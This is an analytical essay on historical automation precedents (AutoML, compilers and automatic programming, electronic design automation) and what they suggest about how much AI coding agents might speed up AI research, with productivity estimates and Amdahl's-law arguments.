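The oldest example is the Evolved Transformer of 2019. An evolutionary search started from the ordinary Transformer and produced a design that combined its attention mechanism with convolutions, according to *Multi-Pass Transformer for Machine Translation* (2020). Google used the design in Meena, a chatbot with 2.6 billion parameters that it presented in January 2020, so a searched architecture was briefly at the frontier. Meena's successor, LaMDA, went back to a more conventional Transformer. The search was also expensive for what it found. *Memory-Efficient Differentiable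 Transformer Architecture Search* (2021) puts its cost at up to $150,000, on 200 of Google's TPU chips, while the paper's own search cost about $1,250 per run and found a network that did slightly better in three of four comparisons.

*Primer* (So et al., 2021) used evolutionary search to rearrange low-level operations such as addition and matrix multiplication, going through about 25,000 candidates. The search had to start from copies of the Transformer because the space was so open that 78 percent of random programs of the same length failed within five minutes of training. At 500 million parameters, the resulting network matched a standard model while using 4.2 times less compute. Most of the gain came from adding a small convolution to the attention mechanism and squaring the output of the activation function ReLU. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so the squared version is f(x)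 = max(0, x)².

Squared ReLU is the most durable product of architecture search in language models. NVIDIA used it in the models described in *NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025), and the first report credits So and colleagues. But its benefit appears to be small. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) compared a standard model of 1.2 billion parameters with 19 modified versions. The version with squared ReLU averaged 48.8 percent across twelve benchmarks, against 48.3 percent for the standard model. Given the number of comparisons, this difference could be due to chance. The study did not directly retest Primer's fourfold saving, because the standard model already had a newer activation function. However, NVIDIA adopted only the activation function from Primer. This suggests that the full saving did not carry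 over to its models, since a company that spends tens of millions of dollars on a training run would hardly ignore a way to cut that cost by three quarters.

The third product is Lion, an optimizer that Chen and colleagues found. Each search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs, but only a tenth needed a trial run because a filter caught duplicates. The whole effort took about 3,000 days of TPU time. Google put Lion into production in its model for predicting clicks on search ads. Chen and colleagues reported that Lion saved up to half of the compute in language modelling, but that its advantage over AdamW was not statistically significant on some large datasets.

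Later tests were less favourable. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) tuned eleven optimizers with equal care on language models of up to 1.2 billion parameters. Lion and others of its type trained less than 1.2 times as fast as AdamW on average. Moonshot AI replaced AdamW in its 2025 model Kimi K2 with a version of Muon, which people had designed.

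Most ideas from human researchers also fail to spread, so automation is not to blame for all of this. *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?* (2021) tested a large number of proposed changes under equal conditions and found that many brought no improvement. Of the 19 modified models that Zhao and colleagues trained, only two clearly beat the standard one, and one of those became unstable at 3 billion parameters. Muon's advantage over AdamW shrank from about 1.4 times to 1.1 times as models grew. So squared ReLU did about as well as a typical human proposal, but automated search lacks a single very large success to make up for its many small ones and failures.

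### The effect on the pace of progress

Large successes matter because they account for most of the measured progress. Researchers express gains from better algorithms in compute, so a method that reaches the same result with a tenth of the computation counts as a tenfold gain. An earlier study estimated that algorithms for training language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to find the sources of this gain. They trained small models with and without the main innovations of the period, measured how the differences grew with scale, and extrapolated to the compute budgets of 2023, which gave a total gain of 3,360 times.

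| Source of the gain | Factor | Share of the total (on a log scale) |
|---|---|---|
| Move from LSTMs to Transformers | 352 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and data | 3.7 | 16% |
| All other changes counted | 2.6 | 12% |

The shares use logarithms because the factors multiply. LSTMs are an older type of network that reads text one piece at a time. The second row refers to a correction in 2022, when DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers had been making models too big for the amount of training data.

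Human researchers made both large contributions. Gundlach and colleagues did not test any architecture found by automated search. The closest thing they tested was SwiGLU, an activation function. One of its components, the Swish function, came from an automated search at Google in 2017, although other researchers had already proposed the same function by hand. Training with SwiGLU was 1.17 times as efficient as training with the function it replaced.

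These figures set a rough ceiling on how much architecture search contributed. If search had produced everything in the last row of the table, which is a far too generous assumption, progress on the log scale would have been 12 percent smaller without it. Search would then have made progress about 1.14 times as fast (1 / 0.88). If search had also produced the whole 6.5-fold gap between 3,360 and the older estimate of 22,000, the figure would be about 1.4, still well below the doubling in the form for the forecast question.

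The estimate has weak points. The largest of Gundlach and colleagues' test models had 29 million parameters, and modest changes to one fitted slope move the total from 3,360 to anywhere between 485 and 35,860. The two large contributions still dominate in all these cases. The analysis also leaves out better training data and ends before the recent gains from reinforcement learning. Automated tuning might have contributed to these improvements, but searched architectures probably contributed little to either.

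The same experiments suggest why automated search missed the big improvements. The Transformer's advantage over LSTMs grew with scale, from about 8-fold when both types of network only had to reach a poor score to 29-fold at a better score and, by extrapolation, 77-fold at the compute levels of 2017. Short runs with little compute would have shown only a small part of this advantage. Chen and colleagues scored each candidate optimizer in at most 20 minutes on one chip, while their target tasks were more than 10,000 times larger. In half of their searches, the programs soon began to improve on the small tasks while getting worse on larger ones. A search can also only find ideas that its search space can express, so choosing filter sizes for convolutional layers could never have produced the Transformer.

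### The best case for AutoML

AutoML was more useful in less visible places, such as internal company tools, than in research papers and leading language models. In 2017 Google engineers described Vizier, an internal service that had become the company's standard tool for choosing model settings. Such services save a little work on each of a great many projects, and people don't publish a paper every time they use one.

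Good settings can also help more than a new method. Wen and colleagues changed only the learning rate in a widely copied training recipe and made a 100-million-parameter model train up to twice as fast. Researchers had reported about the same speedup for many published optimizers, apparently because they had compared them with a badly tuned AdamW. An automatic tuner that finds the right learning rate, where a busy researcher would have copied the old one, helps that model as much as a major invention would.

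AutoML also became very good at tabular data, the rows and columns of ordinary business records. In 2020, Amazon researchers reported that their AutoGluon system beat 99 percent of the human entrants in two data-science contests after four hours of training. MobileNetV3 brought designs found by automated search to phones, where a few milliseconds matter and users number in the billions. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, the training recipe mattered more than architecture search. But that recipe included AutoAugment, a way of altering training images that an automated search had found in 2018, so AutoML deserves part of the credit that seems to belong to human skill.

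These benefits are real, and a forecaster who looks only at language models will underestimate them, but they are weaker evidence about the pace of AI progress. A tuning service should be compared with an engineer who tunes by hand, and the gap between their results is much smaller than the gap between good and bad settings. Automatic tuning also needs many trials, while a company can train its largest model only a few times. Wen and colleagues had to tune on smaller models and extrapolate to their largest, which had only 1.2 billion parameters.

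AutoML automated nearly all of the work inside a fixed search space. Its labour uplift has not been measured, but if tuning took a tenth of researchers' time, Amdahl's law would cap the uplift at a factor of about 1.11. AutoML fell well short of doubling the pace of research, and it replaced no research team.

### When a language model runs the search

Since 2025, several systems have used a language model as the search method. A forecaster has to decide whether to count their results in AutoML's record or in that of language-model agents. A reasonable test is who chooses the problem and the evaluator. If people do, and the machine only proposes candidates, the system is AutoML with a better search method. If the machine also makes those choices, it is doing something AutoML never did.

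Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, from May 2025, adds to the AutoML record. Users supply a program and a way to score it. Gemini models propose edits, and the system keeps the best versions as starting points for more edits. This is the evolutionary method behind Primer and Lion, but with informed changes instead of random ones. According to the announcement, quoted in METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026), AlphaEvolve made an important piece of Gemini's training code, a kernel for multiplying matrices, 23 percent faster, which shortened training by 1 percent.

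Amdahl's law again explains the gap between those two numbers. If speeding up the kernel by 23 percent cuts total training time by 1 percent, the kernel took up only about 5 percent of that time, and even an infinitely fast kernel would have saved only that 5 percent. A 1 percent saving is valuable when training is so expensive, but it is the sort of gain that AutoML has always produced.

Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, released a simpler system, autoresearch, in 2026. A language model edits the script that trains a small model of about 50 million parameters, runs it for five minutes, and keeps the edit if the score improves. The score is the number of bits the small model needs to encode each byte of unseen text, so lower is better. Despite its name, autoresearch also passes the test for AutoML, because Karpathy fixed the goal, the data and the length of each run. Its search space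 is larger than that of older tuners, because the agent can change anything in the training script, while they could only adjust a list of settings.

In *Can LLMs Beat Classical Hyperparameter Optimization Algorithms?*, Ferreira, Wobbe and colleagues (2026) tested whether this freedom helps. They extracted 14 settings from Karpathy's script, gave them to classical tuners and to language models, and let other language models edit the code directly. They gave each method 24 hours of training time on one GPU and repeated every test three times.

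| Method | What it could change | Average best score |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting configuration | – | 0.991 |
| Qwen3.5-27B choosing settings | 14 settings | 0.9904 |
| Random choice | 14 settings | 0.9873 |
| Qwen3.5-27B editing code | The training script | 0.9814 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 editing code | The training script | 0.9770 |
| TPE, a classical tuner | 14 settings | 0.9768 |
| Hybrid of a classical tuner and Opus 4.6 | 14 settings | 0.9739 |

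Claude Opus 4.6, a leading model in early 2026, tied with an algorithm published in 2011, since the gap of 0.0002 is about a tenth of the variation between repeated runs. Several of the methods in which a smaller language model picked the settings did worse than random choice. Some of them ran out of memory in about half of their trials, as random choice also did. The one in the table avoided this problem but hardly moved from its starting point. The classical tuner kept better track of what had already failed. The best method relied mainly on a classical tuner and took suggestions from the language model in 30 percent of trials. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that language models work best alongside classical tuners, not as a replacement for them.

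That conclusion is already less secure than it was in March. *Large Discovery Models* (2026), which appeared in August, reran Karpathy's loop from a starting score of 1.0069. The loop stalled at about 0.9767 after some 255 runs. On the same hardware and with the same five-minute limit, a more elaborate search over programs reached 0.934. That reduction was 2.4 times as large as the loop's, and the paper attributes it to changes in the program. The hybrid in Ferreira and colleagues' test improved on its starting point by only 0.017, compared with 0.073 for the program search. The starting points and hardware differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that changing the code allowed much larger improvements than tuning the 14 settings. Some of AutoML's disappointing record may therefore come from its narrow search spaces, a limit that language models do not share. It is not yet clear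 whether these improvements hold in larger models, where Lion and Primer lost most of their advantage.

As of August 2026, public records did not show that language models had changed the overall rate of such discoveries. That month, METR looked at seven long-running series of improvements to algorithms and found no clear acceleration in any. One is a contest to train a network as fast as possible on CIFAR-10, the dataset that Zoph and Le had used. An AI system from the company Hiverge cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23 percent, which is not unusual for that contest. In another contest, to train a small language model quickly, AI had contributed five of the improvements but only a fairly small share of the total gain. METR finds this puzzling because language models easily beat existing records on individual problems, and notes that AI companies may be keeping their best discoveries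 secret.

Some models also take over work that surrounds the search. OpenAI has said that GPT-5.6 Sol launched and monitored the training of a helper model, and that the resulting changes made text generation more than 15 percent more efficient. AutoML left running and supervising experiments to researchers, so this case is better treated as direct evidence about agents. The other cases can count as evidence about either AutoML or agents, provided that the forecaster doesn't count them as both. Someone who lowers a forecast because AlphaEvolve saved only 1 percent of training time, and then lowers it again because today's agents have produced only small savings, has counted the same result twice.

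## What automatic programming and compilers delivered

AutoML automated a small part of machine-learning research. Compilers automated a much larger part of programming, starting in the 1950s, and programmers came to produce several times as much. A forecaster who starts from compilers will therefore expect more from coding agents than one who starts from AutoML. But programmers were still needed after compilers, and a more ambitious attempt to generate whole programs from descriptions of what people wanted mostly failed.

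### From paper tape to FORTRAN

"Automatic programming" once referred to what we now call an assembler. The software engineer David Parnas looked back at the term in a set of essays about the Strategic Defense Initiative, a planned American missile shield. The oldest paper on the subject that Parnas (1985) knew of dates from the 1940s, when programmers punched holes in paper tape by hand. In it, Saul Gorn asked whether a machine could punch the right holes when the programmer wrote a short code such as CLA.

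Grace Hopper went further with A-0, which ran on the UNIVAC I by 1952. The programmer listed the routines a job needed, and A-0 fetched them from a library and joined them into one program. *The Early Development of Programming Languages* (Knuth and Trabb Pardo, 1976) includes a successor, A-2, in its survey of the first decade of high-level languages. Other systems of the time made the computer imitate a different machine that was easier to program. Backus writes in *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III* that programming and debugging accounted for up to three-quarters of the cost of operating a computer. The early automatic systems he describes saved programmers' time, but they slowed the machine down by a factor of five or ten, and computer time was expensive.

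John Backus's team at IBM set out to avoid that trade-off. Their language, FORTRAN, let scientists write formulas in a form close to ordinary mathematical notation, and a compiler turned the formulas into instructions for the IBM 704 computer. In *The FORTRAN Automatic Coding System*, Backus, Beeber and colleagues (1957) expected it to cut the work of coding and debugging to less than a fifth of what it had been. In one case they report, a programmer who had taken a one-day course and spent some time with the manual wrote a job in four hours, using 47 statements. The compiler turned these into about 1,000 machine instructions in six minutes. The first run gave wrong output because of a mistake in one of his statements, which he found and fixed. He estimated that coding the job by hand might have taken three days, plus debugging, and that the result would not have run appreciably faster.

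If a day means eight working hours, that is a sixfold reduction in coding time. Backus and colleagues admit that one example chosen by a system's own designers is seldom a good measure of its usefulness. But other programmers were evidently convinced. Haldar, in *When Compilers Were the 'AI' That Scared Programmers*, cites a 1958 survey in which the FORTRAN compiler had generated more than half the code running on IBM computers.

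### Why programmers don't read a compiler's output

A compiler's output has to do the same thing as the original program, but it need not follow the program step by step. Backus and colleagues give the example of a formula for the root of a quadratic equation, which contains B/2 twice, once as a square. The FORTRAN compiler worked out the order of operations from the brackets and the usual conventions of algebra. It produced instructions that calculated B/2 only once and squared the result by multiplying instead of calling a slower routine for powers. For programs with loops, it first wrote instructions for an imaginary machine with plenty of index registers, the small stores that keep track of positions in a list. It then analysed the program's flow and rewrote the instructions to use the three index registers that the 704 had.

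The programmer could ignore all this because the language defines what each statement means. Those definitions determine whether the machine code correctly implements the source program, and any difference is a bug in the compiler. They also allowed the programmer in the example to find his mistake without looking at any of the 1,000 instructions.

In *Future Directions for Optimizing Compilers* (2018), Lopes and Regehr call compiler bugs a fact of life, even though compilers ought to be easy to test because they have a well-understood job, run fairly quickly, and give the same output each time for the same input. The strongest guarantee of correctness comes from CompCert, a C compiler with a computer-checked proof that its translation preserves the program's meaning. In the tests in *A formally verified compiler back-end* (2009), CompCert's code ran only 12 percent slower on average than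 code from the widely used compiler GCC at a high optimisation setting.

Most programmers never needed a proof that their compilers were correct. In *Coding agents as the new compilers*, Dash (2026) remembers older colleagues who at first checked the assembly code their tools produced to see whether they liked it, then gradually stopped.

### The gain in productivity

The best-known estimate of what programmers gained from high-level languages comes from *No Silver Bullet* (Brooks, 1986). Frederick Brooks, who had managed the development of IBM's OS/360 operating system, wrote that most observers credited these languages with raising productivity at least fivefold and with making programs more reliable and easier to understand. He was summarizing expert opinion and cited no measurement. The estimate roughly agrees with the FORTRAN example, but that example covers only coding, which is just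 part of a programmer's job.

Brooks mainly wanted to explain why nothing similar would happen again soon. He divided the difficulty of software into essential and accidental difficulty. Essential difficulty lies in deciding exactly what a program should do and designing the interlocking concepts to do it. Accidental difficulty comes from the tools of the day, such as having to think about registers and memory addresses. High-level languages removed accidental difficulty. Brooks predicted that no single development would bring a tenfold improvement within a decade. His reasoning follows Amdahl's law, since removing all the remaining accidental work could bring a tenfold improvement only if that work took up more than nine-tenths of the effort.

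The same arithmetic shows why the first step up from machine code was the most valuable. Suppose a 100-day project in 1955 consisted of 90 days of accidental work and 10 days of essential work. To raise productivity fivefold, a compiler would have to cut the accidental work to 10 days, so that the project took 20. A perfect tool that removed those 10 days of accidental work could then only double productivity. The 90-day share is an assumption, but any similar figure gives the same pattern. Parnas also expected no later language to match the gain from the first ones.

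One estimate suggests that productivity kept rising anyway. *Yannis's Law* (2003) estimates that a good programmer with modern tools should need an hour or two to write a small indexing program that Parnas had said in 1972 would take a week or two. That is a 40-fold improvement in 31 years, or a doubling about every six years. The estimate rests on two guesses about one small program. *Yannis's Law* also attributes part of the gain to reusable code, better education and faster machines, so a forecaster should not attribute all of it to compilers.

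### The gain in speed

Compilers also affect how fast programs run. In 1998 the compiler researcher Todd Proebsting parodied Moore's law, which describes the rapid improvement of computer chips, by proposing that advances in compilers double the speed of programs every 18 years. He reasoned that switching on a compiler's optimisations makes a typical program about four times as fast, which is two doublings. If researchers took 36 years to achieve that, each doubling took 18 years.

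Scott (2001), in *On Proebsting's Law*, tested this on a standard set of programs. Optimisation made programs that work mainly with whole numbers 3.3 times as fast, which Scott converts to about 2.8 percent a year since 1955. It made scientific programs 8.1 times as fast, or about 4.9 percent a year, but this figure is less reliable because the optimised and unoptimised versions came from different compilers. Scott puts the gain from better hardware at 60 percent a year.

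Lopes and Regehr object to the whole method because "unoptimised" has no fixed meaning. Even with its optimisations switched off, a modern compiler uses techniques that early ones lacked. A better test is to compile the same program with an old and a new compiler and run both versions on the same machine. In *On Proebsting's Law*, zeux (2022) did this with two versions of the LLVM compiler released about ten years apart. Code from the newer version usually ran 10 to 20 percent faster but took about twice as long to compile. At that rate, the speed of compiled code would take around 50 years to double. However, the test code was already highly tuned by hand, so there was less for a compiler to improve.

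*Multi-Language Benchmark Generation via L-Systems* (2025) gives a result much closer to Proebsting's. Between versions 5 and 14 of GCC, released nine years apart, the running time of a single artificial test program fell by about 27 percent at a high optimisation setting. The program became 1.37 times as fast, a rate that would double its speed in about 20 years. Depending on the test, compilers have made code faster by somewhere between 1 and 5 percent a year.

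Proebsting suggested that researchers should perhaps work on programmers' productivity instead. But the two gains are not entirely separate. Regehr points out that good optimisation research often makes practical those convenient ways of programming that used to be too slow. Some of the benefit goes to programmers, who can write simpler code. Running old programs through new compilers does not measure that benefit.

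### Programs from specifications

As compilers became common, researchers began to use "automatic programming" for a more ambitious goal, in which the user would describe a problem and the machine would work out a program to solve it. Robert Balzer, who had worked on this since the early 1970s, found that it required much more than a better compiler. In *A 15 Year Perspective on Automatic Programming*, Balzer (1985) explained that the system also had to obtain the specification, establish that it matched what the user intended, and help make it detailed enough to compile.

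Charles Rich and Richard Waters of MIT criticised the popular hope for automatic programming, which they called the "cocktail party" version, in *Automatic Programming* (1988) and *Approaches to Automatic Programming* (1992). In this version, a user who knows nothing about programming writes a brief request, and a system that knows nothing about the user's field returns an efficient program. One of their examples is the software for a cash machine. A brief request could say that the customer inserts a card, enters a password and chooses an amount, but it would leave out the screen layouts, the protection of the passwords, the response time, and what should happen when the connection to the bank fails. Nobody can write all of this down in advance, so a programmer has to fill the gaps sensibly, which requires knowledge of banking as well as programming. Users also change their minds once they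 see a first version.

Rich and Waters concluded that no system could yet be at once fully automatic, usable in every field and suited to people who can't program, so researchers had to give up one of these aims. Those who gave up generality had some success. Brooks mentions systems that generate programs for sorting and for solving some differential equations. In these areas, a few numbers describe the problem and experts already know which method suits which case. Much the same conditions favour AutoML. Brooks could not see how to extend the approach to ordinary software.

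Parnas wrote that automatic programming had always been "a euphemism for programming with a higher-level language" than programmers already had. He argued that writing a specification that sets out a method is itself programming, and that a specification without a method usually leads to a hopelessly inefficient program. He also noted that people make mistakes in specifications just as they do in programs.

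### The number of programmers

In the 1950s, Hopper had trouble persuading managers and colleagues to accept automatic programming, partly because they feared it would make programmers obsolete. According to Haldar's history, programming instead grew from a speciality for a small group of mathematicians and engineers into a mainstream profession. FORTRAN allowed scientists to write their own programs, and COBOL, a language for business, allowed companies to train people with no technical background in a few months.

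Haldar gives no head counts, but the number of programmers clearly grew. If each programmer also became about five times as productive, demand for software must have grown more than fivefold. Rich and Waters call this an extreme elasticity of demand and expected better tools to lead to larger projects rather than smaller teams. Computers also became far cheaper over the same decades, which would have raised demand for software even if everyone had kept writing machine code. The growth in employment therefore shows that compilers did not replace programmers, but we can't tell from it how much of the extra work compilers created.

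### The argument that coding agents are compilers

Several programmers now argue that language models are the next step in this history. In their view, the prompt is the source code, and the Python or C++ that the model returns is the machine code. Haldar made this case in *LLMs are compilers*. At the time, Copilot, an early coding assistant, could solve half of a set of beginners' exercises at the first attempt and 60 percent of the rest after someone reworded the problem. When its output was faulty, developers already tended to change the prompt or write the code themselves rather than debug it. Haldar expected models to become so reliable that nobody would need to inspect their code.

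Dash describes how a team can already work like that. People write the specification, give the agents the context they need, and pay for enough attempts that some can fail. Nobody reads the code, but the team insists on tests, including tests by a named person who is accountable for the result. Dash expects writing elegant Python to become a rare skill, like hand-tuning assembly code, which a few specialists still do when a game console has to run as fast as possible.

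If agents are compilers, Brooks's limit applies to them too, as the programmer James Bennett argues in *Let's talk about LLMs* (April 2026). Language models produce code from a description, which Brooks called automatic programming. Parnas had already explained that this is just programming in a higher-level language. Brooks also advised managers to plan for coding to take only a sixth of a project. At that share, a model that writes code instantly makes the project only 1.2 times as fast.

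Bennett supports this with data from CircleCI, a company that runs automated builds and tests for software teams. In its 2026 report, CircleCI found that most teams' throughput had risen little or not at all. Attempts to merge changes into teams' main code succeeded 70.8 percent of the time, the lowest rate in more than five years and below the 90 percent CircleCI recommends. Bennett argues that more code need not mean more working software, so the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic doesn't refute the argument.

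This is the most careful version of the compiler argument, and its theory is sound, but the cap of 1.2 is much less certain than it implies. A planning rule from the 1970s may not describe AI researchers. If coding used to take half of their time, as Kwa assumes, the cap is 2. More importantly, the cap applies only if agents only write code. CircleCI's figures describe software teams in general, and many of them may not yet have adapted their reviews and tests to a much larger volume of code.

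### Where the comparison fails

The programmer George Hotz agrees that a compiler is the best model of a coding AI, but thinks the AI is a bad compiler. Two versions of an ordinary compiler may produce different instructions, but both must follow the language's definition, and English has no such definition. The same prompt can produce different programs on different runs, and a small change in one part of a prompt can alter the whole output.

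The missing definition is the most serious of these problems. Even if a developer removed the randomness, so that a prompt always gave the same program, there would still be no standard for judging whether the program was right. Programmers who trust a compiler can rely on it for every program they write, but they have to check that each new program from an agent does what they wanted, so the work of checking grows with the amount of code.

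Tests can replace some of the reading, but only for cases somebody thought to test. Bennett gives the example of Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, which used some agents to rebuild Next.js, a popular web framework, and others to review the code. The first public version could not run the framework's own default application and reportedly had many security holes. The developers had carried over the original tests feature by feature and missed one that checked what happens when a security-related file is incomplete. Next.js was an unusually favourable case because it already had a large set of tests.

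These differences make agents less useful than compilers, but agents can do work that no compiler does. Balzer's list of what automatic programming requires shows this.

| Part of the job | With a compiler | With a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Obtain the specification | Programmer | Person and agent; the agent fills many gaps |
| Establish that it is what the user wants | Programmer and user | User, often by trying a version that the agent built |
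| Make it detailed enough to compile | Programmer | Mostly the agent |
| Translate it into machine instructions | Compiler | Compiler |

An agent passes its code to a compiler rather than replacing it. It takes over much of the work in the third row, where programmers used to spend their time, and some of the work in the first. Rich and Waters thought this would require a system with expert knowledge of every field, an understanding of ordinary English, and the judgement to make reasonable assumptions when a request was vague. They saw no sign that AI was close to providing this, but language models now provide a good deal of it. If someone asks a model for cash-machine software without mentioning lost connections, it will still make some sensible decisions about how to handle them.

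The amount of specification work agents can take on therefore matters more than whether they resemble compilers. In June 2025, Willison wrote that a skilled person with a deep understanding of the field had to set the agent a clear task. The agent then wrote code, ran it, looked at the errors and tried again. Osmani, in *The Factory Model*, describes agents that work from a specification for hours and increasingly for days, setting up their own software, writing tests and looking up solutions online. People still define the outcome and review the result. Bennett argues that a true silver bullet would have to reduce essential difficulty, and that today's users still do the specifying and designing themselves. Users do set the overall goal, but an agent makes many smaller design decisions during a day of unsupervised work.

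### What the precedent predicts

Compilers have a different record on each of the four outcomes.

| Outcome | Record of compilers | Forecast if agents follow it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks automated | Nearly all translation into machine code, but not the choice of what to build | Agents write nearly all the code within a few years |
| Labour uplift | About fivefold for programming, by common estimate | A large gain at first, then smaller ones |
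| Pace of progress | Compiled code 1 to 5 percent faster a year; no measure for software as a whole | No clear forecast |
| Replacement | None; the profession grew | Researchers stay, and move on to larger projects |

The figure for labour uplift needs a date because the form for the forecast question covers what happened within ten years. Brooks was writing almost thirty years after FORTRAN and credited the progressive use of high-level languages, so part of the fivefold gain may have come after the first decade. But he thought the first languages had contributed most of it, and programmers adopted FORTRAN very quickly, so a large gain within a decade is likely, though nobody measured it.

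The speed of compiled code is a poor substitute for the missing entry on pace. It shows how slowly one product of compiler research improved, but people mainly wanted compilers so they could write more software. There is no good record of how fast software as a whole was improving before 1957, so we can't tell whether the rate doubled.

Greenblatt's rough formula implies that a fivefold labour uplift like this one would make AI research 2.4 times as fast (5^0.55) with compute held constant. Yet the more relaxed observers at the CSET workshop used this precedent as an example of something mundane. The estimate assumes, however, that agents make all of a researcher's work five times as productive. If they do so only for coding, and coding is half of the job, Amdahl's law reduces the uplift to 1.67, and the formula gives research that is only 1.3 times as fast.

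## What electronic design automation delivered

Electronic design automation (EDA) software runs on the chips it helps to design. This feedback loop has been going for about fifty years, so chips are a natural place to look for runaway progress. The number of transistors on a chip kept doubling about every two years, but the doublings did not speed up, and they took more and more people.

### From description to layout

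In 1975, engineers drew the roughly 3,500 transistors of the 6502 processor by hand on acetate sheets, as the programmer Matt Godbolt (2025) recounts in *AI coding*. The largest chips today have more than a hundred billion transistors. Engineers now start by writing a register-transfer-level description, a text that specifies what the chip should do at each tick of its clock. For example, one line might add two stored numbers and store the sum. Software turns this text into a layout, the set of shapes that a factory prints on silicon.

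| Step | What happens | Who does it |
|---|---|---|
| Description | Sets out how data moves and changes at each tick | Engineers, in text since the 1990s |
| Synthesis | Turns the text into a network of logic gates, small circuits that each perform one logical operation | Software, since about 1990 |
| Placement | Gives every gate a position and keeps connected gates close together | Software; chipmakers had it first, design teams by 1993 |
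| Routing | Draws the wires between the gates | Software, over the same period |
| Verification | Checks that the description does what people want, and that the layout matches it, runs fast enough and obeys the factory's rules | Software runs the checks, but engineers decide what to test |

*R&D Trends of LSI Design Technology* (Komatsu and Nomura, 2005) describes how engineers specified shapes in the 1970s, drew circuit diagrams in the 1980s, and switched to text in the 1990s. The number of elements on a chip grew about 100-fold each decade, but an engineer can think about only so many at once, so each part of the description had to represent more of the chip.

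Software now does nearly all synthesis, placement and routing in chip design. As with a compiler, the resulting circuit has to do what the designer's description states, so a program can compare the two. But there is often no complete statement of what the description itself should do, which is why much of verification still needs people.

### What a chip would have cost to design

The International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the chip industry's forecasting project, estimated the savings from better design methods. According to its *Design* (2011), the hardware of a typical chip for portable consumer devices cost $25.7 million to design in 2011 and would have cost about $7.7 billion without the innovations of 1993 to 2009.

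The model behind these figures is simple:

design cost = (gates on the chip ÷ gates per designer per year) × yearly cost of a designer and tools

The chip had 48.9 million gates. In 1990 a designer could complete about 4,000 gates a year, so the chip would have taken some 12,000 designer-years. By 2011 a designer could complete 1.2 million a year, which cut the work to 41 designer-years. Designers had become 300 times as productive, and $7.7 billion is 300 times $25.7 million, so the larger cost figure is just the productivity estimate converted to dollars. Without the new methods, companies would have designed smaller chips rather than pay $7.7 billion.

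The roadmap also lists what each innovation contributed. Grouping the entries by type gives a rather different impression of the 300-fold gain.

| Source of the gain, 1990–2011 | Factor |
|---|---|
| Reusing blocks that someone had already designed | about 18 |
| Filling a chip with many identical processor cores | 2 |
| Better software tools and higher-level descriptions | 5 |
| Engineers who take a block through every step themselves | 1.6 |

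Only the factor of 5 comes mainly from automation, and it happens to equal the usual estimate for compilers. It may be too low, because engineers also need software to fit ready-made blocks together and the count starts in 1990, after the move away from drawing by hand. Even so, most of the gain came from reusing existing designs.

The underlying data are also weak. Design & Reuse's *DAC 2011* (2011) reports complaints that the roadmap's well-known cost chart rested on one company's figures for a single design. The roadmap cites a Japanese estimate of productivity in 1999 that is six times higher than its own. The size of the claimed saving also depends on the starting date. The 2001 edition, ITRS's *Design* (2001), put the cost of a chip at $15 million, against $342 million without the innovations since 1993, a ratio of 23. The 2013 edition counted only innovations after 2000. Kahng, Lee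 and Li's *Measuring Progress and Value of IC Implementation Technology* (2016) quotes its figures as $45.4 million with those innovations and $1 billion without them, a ratio of 22. A forecaster can safely conclude that design methods made engineers many times as productive, but can't safely use 300 as the labour uplift from software.

### The design productivity gap

In 1997 the industry consortium SEMATECH warned that manufacturing capability was growing by about 40 percent a year, while designers' productivity was growing by only about 20 percent. At those rates, a company would need 4.7 times as many designers after ten years to use everything its factory could make (1.4¹⁰ / 1.2¹⁰). Komatsu and Nomura give growth rates of 58 and 21 percent, which would require 14 times as many designers.

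According to Harry Foster's *Why the design productivity gap never happened* (2013), the industry never felt the effects. Foster, a verification specialist at the EDA company Siemens, later gave two reasons in *Out of the Verification Crisis* (2021): design automation kept improving, and companies began to buy ready-made blocks from each other. According to the 2011 roadmap, designers also filled the extra space with memory and repeated cores. These are easy to design, but programmers have to write software that makes good use of them. Software added $14.1 million to the cost of the roadmap's 2011 chip, so some of the work had moved from chip designers to programmers.

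A forecaster who applied Amdahl's law to a fixed list of design tasks in 1997 would have predicted a serious bottleneck. Engineers avoided it by changing what they built, and AI researchers may find similar ways to avoid tasks that agents can't do.

Verification was harder to avoid. A chip that stores n bits can be in 2ⁿ different states, so doubling the number of bits squares the number of states. This is a reason to expect verification to get harder as chips grow, and Foster wrote in 2013 that verification effort was growing at a double-exponential rate. Staffing has grown much more slowly. According to SemiWiki, respondents to the industry survey that Foster's work draws on reported 50 percent more design engineers in 2022 than in 2014 and 144 percent more verification engineers, which is growth of about 12 percent a year for verification engineers. But Semiconductor Engineering's *Productivity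 Keeping Pace With Complexity* took the survey's 2020 edition to show that designs had become larger and design times shorter, while teams stayed about the same size.

Siemens EDA's *2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that verification takes roughly half of project time and that most projects are late. Only 5 percent of respondents who work on chips reported first-silicon success, meaning that the first version they manufactured was good enough to go into production. The figure was 14.4 percent in 2024, which was already the lowest in more than twenty years according to Siemens EDA's *Why First-Silicon Success Is Getting Harder for System Companies*.

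Five percent of the 320 chip respondents is about 16 people, and an unusually large number of participants work on processors for AI and graphics. The survey also changed how it recruits people in 2024, so comparisons with earlier decades are unreliable. The drop since 2024 is harder to dismiss because the method stayed the same. In *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), Foster warns against blaming a single cause and suggests that chips have changed, with more software, more kinds of processor and more safety and security requirements. So the tools may well have improved, but not as fast as chips became harder to verify.

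### Whether the tools sped up progress

The best evidence on the pace of progress comes from economists. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, start from a simple identity:

rate of progress = research productivity × research effort

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines research productivity as the growth rate of chip density divided by research effort. From 1971 to 2014, density doubled about every two years, so its growth rate stayed constant, while research effort grew 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell to an eighteenth of its 1971 level.

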